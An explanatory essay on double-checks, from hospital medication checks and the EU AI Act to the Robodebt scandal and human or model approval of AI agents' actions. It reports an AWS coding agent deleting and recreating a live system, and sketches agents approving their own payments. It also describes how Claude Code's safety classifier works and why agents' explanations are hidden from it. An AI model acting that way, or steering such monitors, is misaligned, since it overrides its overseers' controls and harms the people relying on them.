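Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) studied second checks in everyday work by watching 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 medication doses to 1,523 patients (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*).

The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always complied. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In 3,296 checks, which the researchers call "primed", the first nurse shared information beforehand, such as the name of the drug. These checks brought no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

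Perhaps the hospital should make its checks independent, but 36 independent checks are far too few to show that they work better.

One result suggests that independence is not the only thing that matters. Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses asked for a second check on 416 of 1,577 doses that did not require one, and that errors were less likely and less serious when they did. Nurses who choose to ask for help may pay more attention to the answer than nurses who are following a rule. But the checks were not assigned at random, so the nurses who asked may simply have been more careful.

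Checks can also fail because they skip the step that went wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched hospital teams practice emergencies and counted 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses reviewed the step containing the mistake together and missed it, so an independent calculation might have helped. For the other 15, a better checklist would probably have helped more than a blind check.

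### What blind review costs

The most obvious drawback of blind review is the extra labor. A blind reviewer has to start from the beginning, whereas an informed one can confirm a colleague's reasoning fairly quickly. Someone also has to prepare a file that does not reveal the answer. Hospitals already struggle to provide any second check. According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

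Blind reviewers may also lose information they need. When the FBI reexamined the Madrid print, one of its most experienced examiners would not decide between Mayfield and Daoud without knowing more about the plastic bag and how the Spanish had developed the print. That information helps explain what the examiner sees, unlike the suspect's religion or a colleague's opinion. A laboratory therefore has to decide what to hide from reviewers, and a reviewer who knows too little may refuse to confirm a correct match.

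The least obvious drawback of blind review is that the second reviewer can disagree with the first one's answer but can't say which step in the reasoning was wrong. An informed reviewer with Green's notes could have compared his 15 points with the seven he marked at the start and asked where the others came from. When a blind reviewer disagrees, someone still has to find out who is right, and the second reviewer's refusal may be the mistake. With two independent reviewers, as in the laptop example, fewer bad decisions get through but more good ones are rejected.

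### Two compromises

An organization can reserve blind review for some of its cases. The FBI uses it for those in which a false match is most likely. An organization can also choose cases at random to learn how much informed reviewers defer to the first examiner. Suppose a laboratory declares 2,000 matches a year and sends a random 200 to blind reviewers. If the blind reviewers refuse to confirm 10 of the 200, while informed reviewers refuse only 2 of the other 1,800, the informed reviewers are almost certainly letting doubtful matches through. The random sample directly protects only one suspect in ten, but the laboratory can use it to learn whether it needs to change how it checks the other matches.

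The other compromise is for the second reviewer to examine the prints and record a conclusion that nobody can alter before opening the first reviewer's notes. The two can then discuss any difference, and if one changes position, the original answer stays in the audit trail. This takes about as much labor as blind review but keeps the chance to correct mistakes in reasoning. It is probably the best of these arrangements for complicated or high-stakes decisions.

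Withholding the first answer from the second checker can also take very little extra time when the task is small. For example, a second nurse could work out the dose before hearing the first nurse's figure, which would add little to the 6.4 minutes the check already takes.

### Two people for a biometric match in Europe

Article 14(5) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires a second human check for matches made by remote biometric identification, in which an AI system compares a person's face or other physical features with a database without that person's active involvement. For example, if cameras at a stadium flag a visitor as someone on a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

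It is less clear whether the article would cover a search like the one that produced Mayfield's name. A person who leaves a print on a bag takes no active part in the search, which fits the Act's definition. But lawmakers mainly had cameras in mind, and under the definition, such systems "typically" work at a distance.

The Act does not define "separately", and Article 14(5) does not require an organization to hide one person's answer from the other. The explanatory text at the front of the Act favors a relaxed reading, since it says that both people may work for the same organization, that one of them may operate the system, and that it could be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically. The most natural reading is that each person has to examine the match and reach a conclusion, rather than just countersign the other's. The second person may still know what the first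 decided, and both will normally know the computer's result, since that is what they are confirming.

One argument supports a stricter reading of the word. Under Article 14, overseers of high-risk AI are also expected to be aware that they may rely too much on its output, and a second person who adopts the first one's answer does nothing to reduce that risk. A court might find this persuasive, but an organization that shows both answers on the same screen has a good case that it is complying. For a better safeguard, the software could hide the first answer until the second person has entered one.

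The two-person requirement has wide exemptions. It does not apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveler's face with their passport photo. Military and national security uses fall outside the whole Act. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law may also waive the requirement as disproportionate. People can lose their freedom over a false match in these areas, so this last exemption lets the check be dropped where it may matter most. Police still may not make a decision that legally harms someone based only on such a system's output, but one person's review could be enough to satisfy that rule.

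Article 14(5) was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed it, along with most of the Act's other requirements for this category of high-risk AI, to December 2, 2027.

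## Robodebt: warnings that did not stop an automated debt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government computer system calculated supposed debts for hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and staff checked little of its work. Critics called the scheme Robodebt. Government lawyers had questioned its method in 2014, and front-line staff, charities and tribunal members objected later. The government kept using the method until November 2019.

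Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into the scheme, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. She reported in July 2023, and her overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and had the experts on welfare law. This was a sensible separation of duties, because the department that wanted to run the scheme needed another department's view on whether it was legal.

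### A debt that never existed

Suppose a cook earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so she is entitled to the full amount.

The tax office knows only that her employer paid her A$26,000 that year. The Robodebt system divided such totals evenly, a method called income averaging. If it spread her pay over all 26 fortnights, it would treat her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. The supposed overpayment is then

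0.50 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 per fortnight

or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The system also added a 10% penalty automatically, for a total of A$6,435. She actually owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular work. The law allows averaging in a few specific circumstances, and before Robodebt, officers rarely used it, usually with the recipient's agreement. In 2014, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts officers had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it should have worried anyone planning to use averaging on a large scale.

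### The checks that disappeared

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to provide details of each payment.

Under Robodebt, Human Services could raise a debt using only the yearly income total from the tax office. It planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three past years with as little staff involvement as possible, because the expected savings depended on it. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers used to review in a year.

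Recipients had to go online and explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system averaged their income. The cook might well agree, since A$26,000 is the correct total, and nobody would have warned her that agreeing could create a debt.

Recipients could incur a debt simply by not replying, as happens with some automated US tax penalties. Those who did reply might have to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Officials also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

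Human Services tested the process on 2,600 people in 2015, and about 60% did not respond. Officials therefore knew before the full launch that most debts were likely to be based on averaging. By January 27, 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

The lack of human checks was only part of the problem. Staff ran the first version manually from July 2015, and they also averaged people's income when they did not reply. In 2017, after heavy criticism, the minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, had staff complete a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but the unlawful debts continued. Checking only that the computer has divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly does not protect anyone. The old reviews had worked better because officers obtained new evidence from employers.

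### How the legal warning disappeared

In June 2014, compliance officials at Human Services, who were not lawyers, wrote that the law was no barrier to their idea. They relied on a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in certain circumstances. That November, lawyers at Social Services advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

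Social Services sent its objections to Human Services in January 2015. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, passed them to his compliance officials with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed the references to averaging and the need for new legislation from a draft brief for ministers.

The final brief, dated February 12, mentioned that Social Services thought new legislation was necessary, but it did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then minister for Social Services, signed the brief on February 20 and agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to the law.

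Eleven days later, the version for Cabinet did not mention averaging or any legal risk. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the government would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on March 25.

Holmes pointed out that the missing legislation would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and that the public would certainly have objected. This gave the officials a strong reason to avoid the question of whether the scheme needed legislation.

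Withnell also told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that he had deliberately misled them. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had received strong advice against the proposal in January. Holmes accepted that Wilson did not know in March that averaging was still part of the plan, but found that Wilson had avoided asking too closely because the minister wanted the scheme.

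The separation between the departments failed because Social Services, which understood the law, relied on the other department to describe the scheme. Social Services could have asked for a worked example like the cook's, which would have shown within minutes whether the system still used averaging.

### What each approver relied on

| Who | What they knew | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officials at Human Services | Social Services had objected | Their misreading of the law and past use of averaging |
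| Morrison | His February brief mentioned the need for new legislation | A later statement that no legislation was needed |
| Marise Payne, minister for Human Services in 2015 | The contents of the February brief and the Cabinet proposal | The assurances in the Cabinet proposal |
| Other ministers on the Cabinet committee | The proposal, which did not mention averaging | The same assurances |
| Tudge, minister for Human Services from 2016 | Critics were attacking averaging | The Cabinet decision, which he believed bound him |
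| Christian Porter, minister for Social Services in 2017 | The scheme used averaging | His general knowledge of how proposals reach Cabinet |

The later ministers relied on Cabinet, which had relied on the proposal. But in early January 2017, Human Services still had no legal advice, internal or external, on the way the scheme used averaging. Each minister assumed that somebody earlier had checked whether the scheme was legal, so their approvals added almost no evidence that it was.

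Holmes found that Payne was entitled to rely on the Cabinet proposal, because Payne had no reason to expect officials to use averaging contrary to its wording. But Holmes found that Porter could not rationally have been satisfied that the scheme was legal, because he had not read the proposal and should have asked for the legal advice.

Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. He also relied on the checklist attached to the proposal, which indicated that no legislation was needed. Holmes rejected the first claim as untrue and found that he should have asked why legislation was apparently no longer needed. The difference between him and Payne is small, but Morrison had personally agreed to work on new legislation and then took a proposal to Cabinet without it.

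Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, accepted that the proposal was apt to mislead Cabinet and called her failure to correct it an "oversight". Holmes did not believe someone so experienced could have overlooked the problem, and concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent.

### Warnings inside the department

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, noticed that staff working on the manual version could no longer collect the information they needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then two more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote directly to Campbell. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

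A brief on the results of the 2015 trial also stopped partway up the hierarchy. Staff drafted it for Campbell, but Withnell decided not to send it. Holmes thought that either somebody had told Campbell the results orally or officials were afraid to give her bad news.

These warnings went to managers who had promised savings. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Taylor had the evidence but no power to stop a debt, and the people with that power would have had to explain the lost savings.

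In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to Tudge about the inaccurate debts. He fixed some practical problems but left averaging in place. By July 2017 he also knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor.

Human Services publicly defended itself by pointing out that about 80% of its letters had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. The more serious errors were probably among the 80%, because some of those debts were based only on averaging.

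One senior official, Campbell's temporary replacement Mr. Jackson, requested legal advice on averaging on January 6, 2017. Holmes found that Campbell had officials stop work on the advice because she feared the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful. Holmes also criticized the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, for not recommending outside advice when her own staff could produce only weak arguments for averaging. Musolino said that a colleague had been collating the staff's advice and that she had not read the key document, but Holmes rejected this explanation.

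### What officials told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments but cannot order changes, began investigating Robodebt in January 2017, including whether it was legal.

Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient gave no other information. The lawyer cited no statute or court decision, and Holmes found that pressure had influenced the advice. Social Services sent the new advice to the Ombudsman without the contrary advice from 2014.

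When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed its plan so that recipients could correct their income figures, and that this removed the need for legislation. The plan had always included that opportunity. Officials also withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the same scheme.

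The Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. She told its investigators that she had believed the scheme did not use averaging. Holmes had already rejected a similar claim because Wilson had attended a presentation in March 2016 where slides showed that the scheme used averaging.

In April 2017 Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, criticized how hard the system was to use and understand. He reported that the scheme had "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" to individuals, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). But he did not question whether the law allowed averaging, and concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law.

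The departments' deception explains much, but not all, of this failure. By then the Ombudsman's office had two contradictory legal opinions and an unconvincing explanation of why they differed. It could have sought its own legal opinion or reported that the question was unresolved. Human Services staff also contributed a good deal to the report, which weakened the office's independence from the people it was investigating.

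The investigation ended up protecting the scheme because ministers and officials cited its report as proof of legality to journalists, opposition politicians and a critical Senate committee. When the Ombudsman's office raised the issue again in 2018, Human Services replied that averaging used the best available evidence, and persuaded the office to leave legality out of its next report. That report found "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019).

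### Tribunal decisions that changed one case at a time

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but few could tell from the department's letters how it had calculated the amount. Several tribunal members canceled debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned.

Human Services disagreed with these decisions but did not appeal them. It corrected the debt of each person who had won and continued averaging other people's income. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which might have ruled clearly against the scheme.

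The departments' own rules should have prevented this. The head of Social Services had to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy. Human Services was supposed to refer cases that raised significant legal errors or policy issues, but mostly failed to do so until mid-2018. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so recipients could not easily learn that others had won with the same argument.

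The referral in 2018 led Social Services to ask a private law firm for advice. In August the firm advised in a draft opinion that the law did not permit the department to determine benefits by averaging tax office figures. Social Services never had the firm finalize the draft and did not act on it.

### The court cases that ended averaging

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove Masterton's debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions.

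The Solicitor-General's answer in September matched the central point of the 2014 advice, that averaging could not establish a debt without other evidence that a person had earned a steady income. The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on averaging.

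The lawsuits succeeded partly because the department could no longer choose which legal advice to follow and had to either defend averaging before a judge or concede. The court's declaration also addressed the method behind all the debts, whereas a tribunal member could cancel only individual ones. Even so, Human Services nearly avoided a ruling through the tactic it used against Masterton, and a recipient without a lawyer might well have accepted a canceled debt and dropped the case.

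### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Bill Shorten, a later minister, put the number affected at 433,000, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. His figure presumably includes people who had not yet repaid anything.

Recipients had also started a class action, which the government settled in November 2020 on the day the trial was due to begin. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, after members of the class action appealed using evidence from the Royal Commission.

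### The corruption inquiry

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. In June 2024 it argued that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated investigations were oppressive for the people concerned, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The commission began an investigation in April 2025, led by a deputy commissioner because the commissioner had a conflict of interest.

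The investigators found new evidence. Withnell told them he had written the changes that made it look as if the scheme would not use averaging, and that he had always known it would. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, Campbell and Musolino.

The two inquiries disagreed about Withnell's purpose. Holmes concluded that he meant to mislead Cabinet. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that he meant to mislead Social Services, but thought he might have come to accept his colleagues' view that no legislation was needed.

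The two commissions also differed on Morrison. The Anti-Corruption Commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, wrote that the findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet and showed that his evidence about averaging was not untrue. The findings are a good answer to a charge of corruption, but they don't rule out that he failed to ask an obvious question.

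The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Prosecutors could not use what the two had told its investigators, and the remaining evidence was too weak for a criminal conviction.

### New rules on automated decisions

Many of Holmes's 57 recommendations address particular failures in this chain. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials attach to a budget proposal any legal advice on whether it needs legislation, and that departments finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

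Attaching the original advice is probably the most valuable of these changes, because Cabinet would have seen the lawyers' doubts even if Withnell had edited everything else. The Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

Rules for automated decisions have taken longer. Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework, with plain explanations, a clear way to challenge decisions and published rules that outside experts could examine. The government was still developing one in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require risk assessments and generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill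 2026* (2026) listed it as before parliament that month.

Disclosure has been poor in the meantime. The Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies that may legally automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. None had published guidelines on how they use automation.

A newer dispute concerns software that, since November 2025, has decided how much home care funding older people can get. Human assessors enter the information but cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. In October 2026 the Ombudsman called the system unfair and found that the responsible agency had not implemented Holmes's recommendations on transparency, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

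Robodebt had too few people checking its debts, whereas assessors in the home care system see the case but cannot change the outcome. Since July, they have been able to refer mistakes to the health department, but the Ombudsman doubts this is enough and wants the law to let them correct the result themselves. The Senate has passed a bill to allow this, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it.

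## AI agents at work: who approves what an agent proposes

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending failed in a mainland China region. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. (An AI agent takes actions, such as changing files or sending payments, as well as producing text.) Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

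Kiro was using an engineer's permissions. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access. It also reported that the engineer did not need the approval from a second person that AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default. Amazon did not say in either statement whether the engineer had approved the deletion or had turned off Kiro's authorization requests. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon told GeekWire that it happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

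The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. An engineer with that role could have deleted the system by hand, as Amazon argues. But companies will sometimes set access rights wrongly, and a second approver limits the damage when they do. Amazon seems to have accepted this, because it then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

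A similar dispute followed four serious outages of Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied adding any such requirement. It said that only one outage involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. A rule that covered only agents' actions would not have applied in this case, because a person made the change.

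### One account, several duties

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a company has to ask whose authority an agent was exercising, and for what task, as well as which credential it used. Otherwise the company risks the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the requester does not have. For example, an intern who isn't allowed to change a supplier's bank details could get a shared finance agent to change them.

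Suppose a company receives the $30,000 bill for twenty laptops and divides the work like this:

| Duty | Person who answers for it | Software that helps | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Rosa, accounts clerk | Invoice agent | Read the bill and draft the payment |
| Approving | Daniel, department manager | None | Nothing |
| Paying | Mei, treasurer | Payment program | Send payments that Daniel has approved |
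| Reconciling | Omar, controller's office | Checking agent | Read the bank statement and the accounts, but change neither |

This arrangement works until Daniel goes on leave and Rosa temporarily gets his approval rights. Rosa knows she isn't allowed to approve a bill she prepared. But if the invoice agent works through her account, it can now approve bills too. If she tells it to get the laptops paid for by Friday, it may approve the bill itself as one more step in the task. The company can prevent this by giving the agent its own account, with permission only to draft payments.

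Separation of duties can also fail when each person uses a separate agent. Suppose Daniel returns to a backlog and has an agent approve every bill under $50,000. The records show that Rosa prepared the payment and Daniel approved it, although neither of them has read the bill. If a thief has changed the bill's bank account number, both agents may accept it because the supplier's name and the amount are right. Omar's checking agent will also miss the change if it compares only amounts.

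The basic rule is that whoever proposes an action must not approve it. With agents, the rule also has to cover the people who direct them. If someone prepares a payment, neither they nor any agent acting under their authority or on their instructions should approve it.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Requiring human approval does not ensure that anyone examines the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93%.

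Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people defer to the agent. To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

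Suppose that an attentive reviewer would catch 90% of such commands and that an inattentive one approves everything. If a share *d* of the reviews were inattentive, then

(1 − *d*) × 0.9 = 0.136

which gives *d* ≈ 0.85. On that assumption, about 85% of the reviews were approvals without judgment. Some testers may instead have failed to recognize the danger. But testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests, and people do not usually become less skilled within a session. Habit or fatigue is a more likely explanation for the decline.

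The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and because the testers, who were not working on their own projects, had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. However, real users also try to avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

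Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of these rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but users evidently read the plans. This suggests that a company should ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Daniel is more likely to examine one weekly list of unusual bills than 200 separate approval requests.

### When a model approves another model's work

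Anthropic responded by letting software handle most approvals. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside what the user asked for.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

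The classifier's and the testers' mistakes were also correlated. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

The classifier did somewhat worse on actions from real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic does not consider it a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

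The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to steer the classifier toward a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers restored the explanations and the other material, the classifier did worse on the test of dangerous actions.

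### Whether two copies of one model are two parties

Suppose Rosa's invoice agent and Daniel's approving agent are copies of the same model. They have separate accounts and names, but neither can be held accountable for a wrong payment, and nothing in NIST's rules supports counting them as two people. For accountability, the number of parties depends on how many of the people responsible for the agents actually make a decision.

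The two copies could still catch each other's errors, but they will probably share many mistakes if they receive the same bill and similar instructions. For example, if the invoice agent passes 10 of 100 bad bills, its copy might catch only one of those 10, whereas an equally accurate reviewer with unrelated mistakes would catch nine.

A copy of the proposing agent can be a more useful approver if it has different information. For example, it could take the supplier's bank account number from the original contract instead of from the bill. The company should then measure the benefit by giving both agents bills with known faults and counting how many get past both. A different model might make fewer of the same mistakes as the proposing agent, but the company would need to test that too.

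When one agent in Claude Code hands part of a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so any task the first agent invents looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handoff, when it is still possible to see whether the user asked for it.

Two copies of one model should therefore count as one party. The second copy can be a useful check, but a payment that requires two parties still needs approval from a person who did not prepare it.

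### What an approval has to fix

An agent can treat approval of one action as permission for another. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Surapani and colleagues describe an authorization in terms of the people and agents through whom the authority passed, the operation, its target and details, the scope, the time and the evidence. For the laptop bill, a valid approval could look like this:

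| What the approval fixes | The laptop bill |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay invoice 4471, for $30,000, to the supplier's account ending in 2208 |
| Scope | This payment only, from the equipment budget |
| Approver | Daniel, through his own account |
| Evidence | The order, the signed delivery record and the supplier's contract |
| Expiry | Friday at 5 p.m., or sooner if the bill or bank details change |

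If the agent later finds a different account number, it has to ask for approval again. The payment program should enforce this by comparing each payment with the approval, because an agent that misreads the approval may also misjudge whether it still applies.

The evidence has to be current as well as relevant. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk policy the company had revised about a year earlier. The old and new versions are in the same database, and no record shows which one the agent used. Amazon's outdated wiki caused a similar problem in practice. An approval should therefore record the version of each document it relied on.

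### Testing whether the agent obeys the decision

A precise approval is useless if the software ignores it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) audits what agents do after a person approves or rejects a proposed action. It tests whether rejected work stops and whether approved work gets done. Both tests are needed because an agent that did nothing would pass the first, and one that did everything would pass the second.

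Three AI models each handled 100 simulated retail cases, such as canceling an order or changing an address. Each case ran once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions but left 7 of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one unfinished case, the customer had approved two cancellations, but the agent made only one and asked again about the other. In another, which was not clearly a mistake, the agent stopped because it had found a price difference that the customer might reasonably want to know about.

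The software that runs the models caused larger failures. When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks tested, with each of the three models. Sending the approvals separately avoided the problem. Another framework, CrewAI, saved the approvals but lost 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. After the researchers repaired its scheduling code, all 672 went through.

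A third framework, Agno, acted on approvals that should have lapsed. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that enough money stayed in reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, and the software made the transfer anyway. In another test, the person sent a message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving another, but the software made the first transfer before it processed that message. Each failure occurred in all four relevant test cases with every model.

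Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that people use to connect AI models with services such as email and social media. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the action after a person clicked "Reject". Three of these never checked the person's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its path for rejections but recorded the status as "Approved", and changing that word fixed it. The researchers intercepted the outgoing requests, so the tests sent nothing.

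These numbers do not show how often approvals fail in practice, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal faults and repeated many of them. But they do show that an auditor cannot rely on the presence of an approval button, since all four faulty workflows passed a check that looked only for an approval step. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, it took two lawsuits to show that the chairman's objections had not stopped the cancellations. Testing software is much easier, because an auditor can reject a harmless test payment and see whether it goes out.

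### COSO's guidance for companies

The main private-sector guidance on these questions comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and auditing bodies. Its general framework for internal control has seventeen principles, as GAO's Green Book does. In February 2026, COSO applied its principles to AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*.

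COSO advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. It suggests separating the AI's assistance from the authoritative decision where mistakes could have serious business or legal effects. The amount of human checking should depend on the risk.

COSO also recommends that anyone who can configure an AI system not be allowed to approve or review its output. This adds configuration to the four duties in the laptop example. Suppose Omar's checking agent automatically accepts any match it rates at least 95% certain. Someone who can lower that threshold to 50% can in effect approve thousands of doubtful matches without opening one. COSO would require several people to approve such a change and would have the company check a sample of results afterward.

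COSO warns that agents can create hidden conflicts when they decide where work goes next. An agent that sends each bill for approval to whichever manager is available might send one to the person who prepared it. COSO recommends simulating changes to routing rules before they go live, which is useful because a conflict may appear only when someone is on leave.

For financial reporting, COSO distinguishes relying on AI from just using it. A manager who approves the AI's proposed matches based only on its output is relying on it. The company must then keep records of the instructions, settings and model version, and meet the usual standards of evidence. If someone repeats the matching on all the items or a sample, COSO does not count the use of AI as reliance and may accept less evidence.

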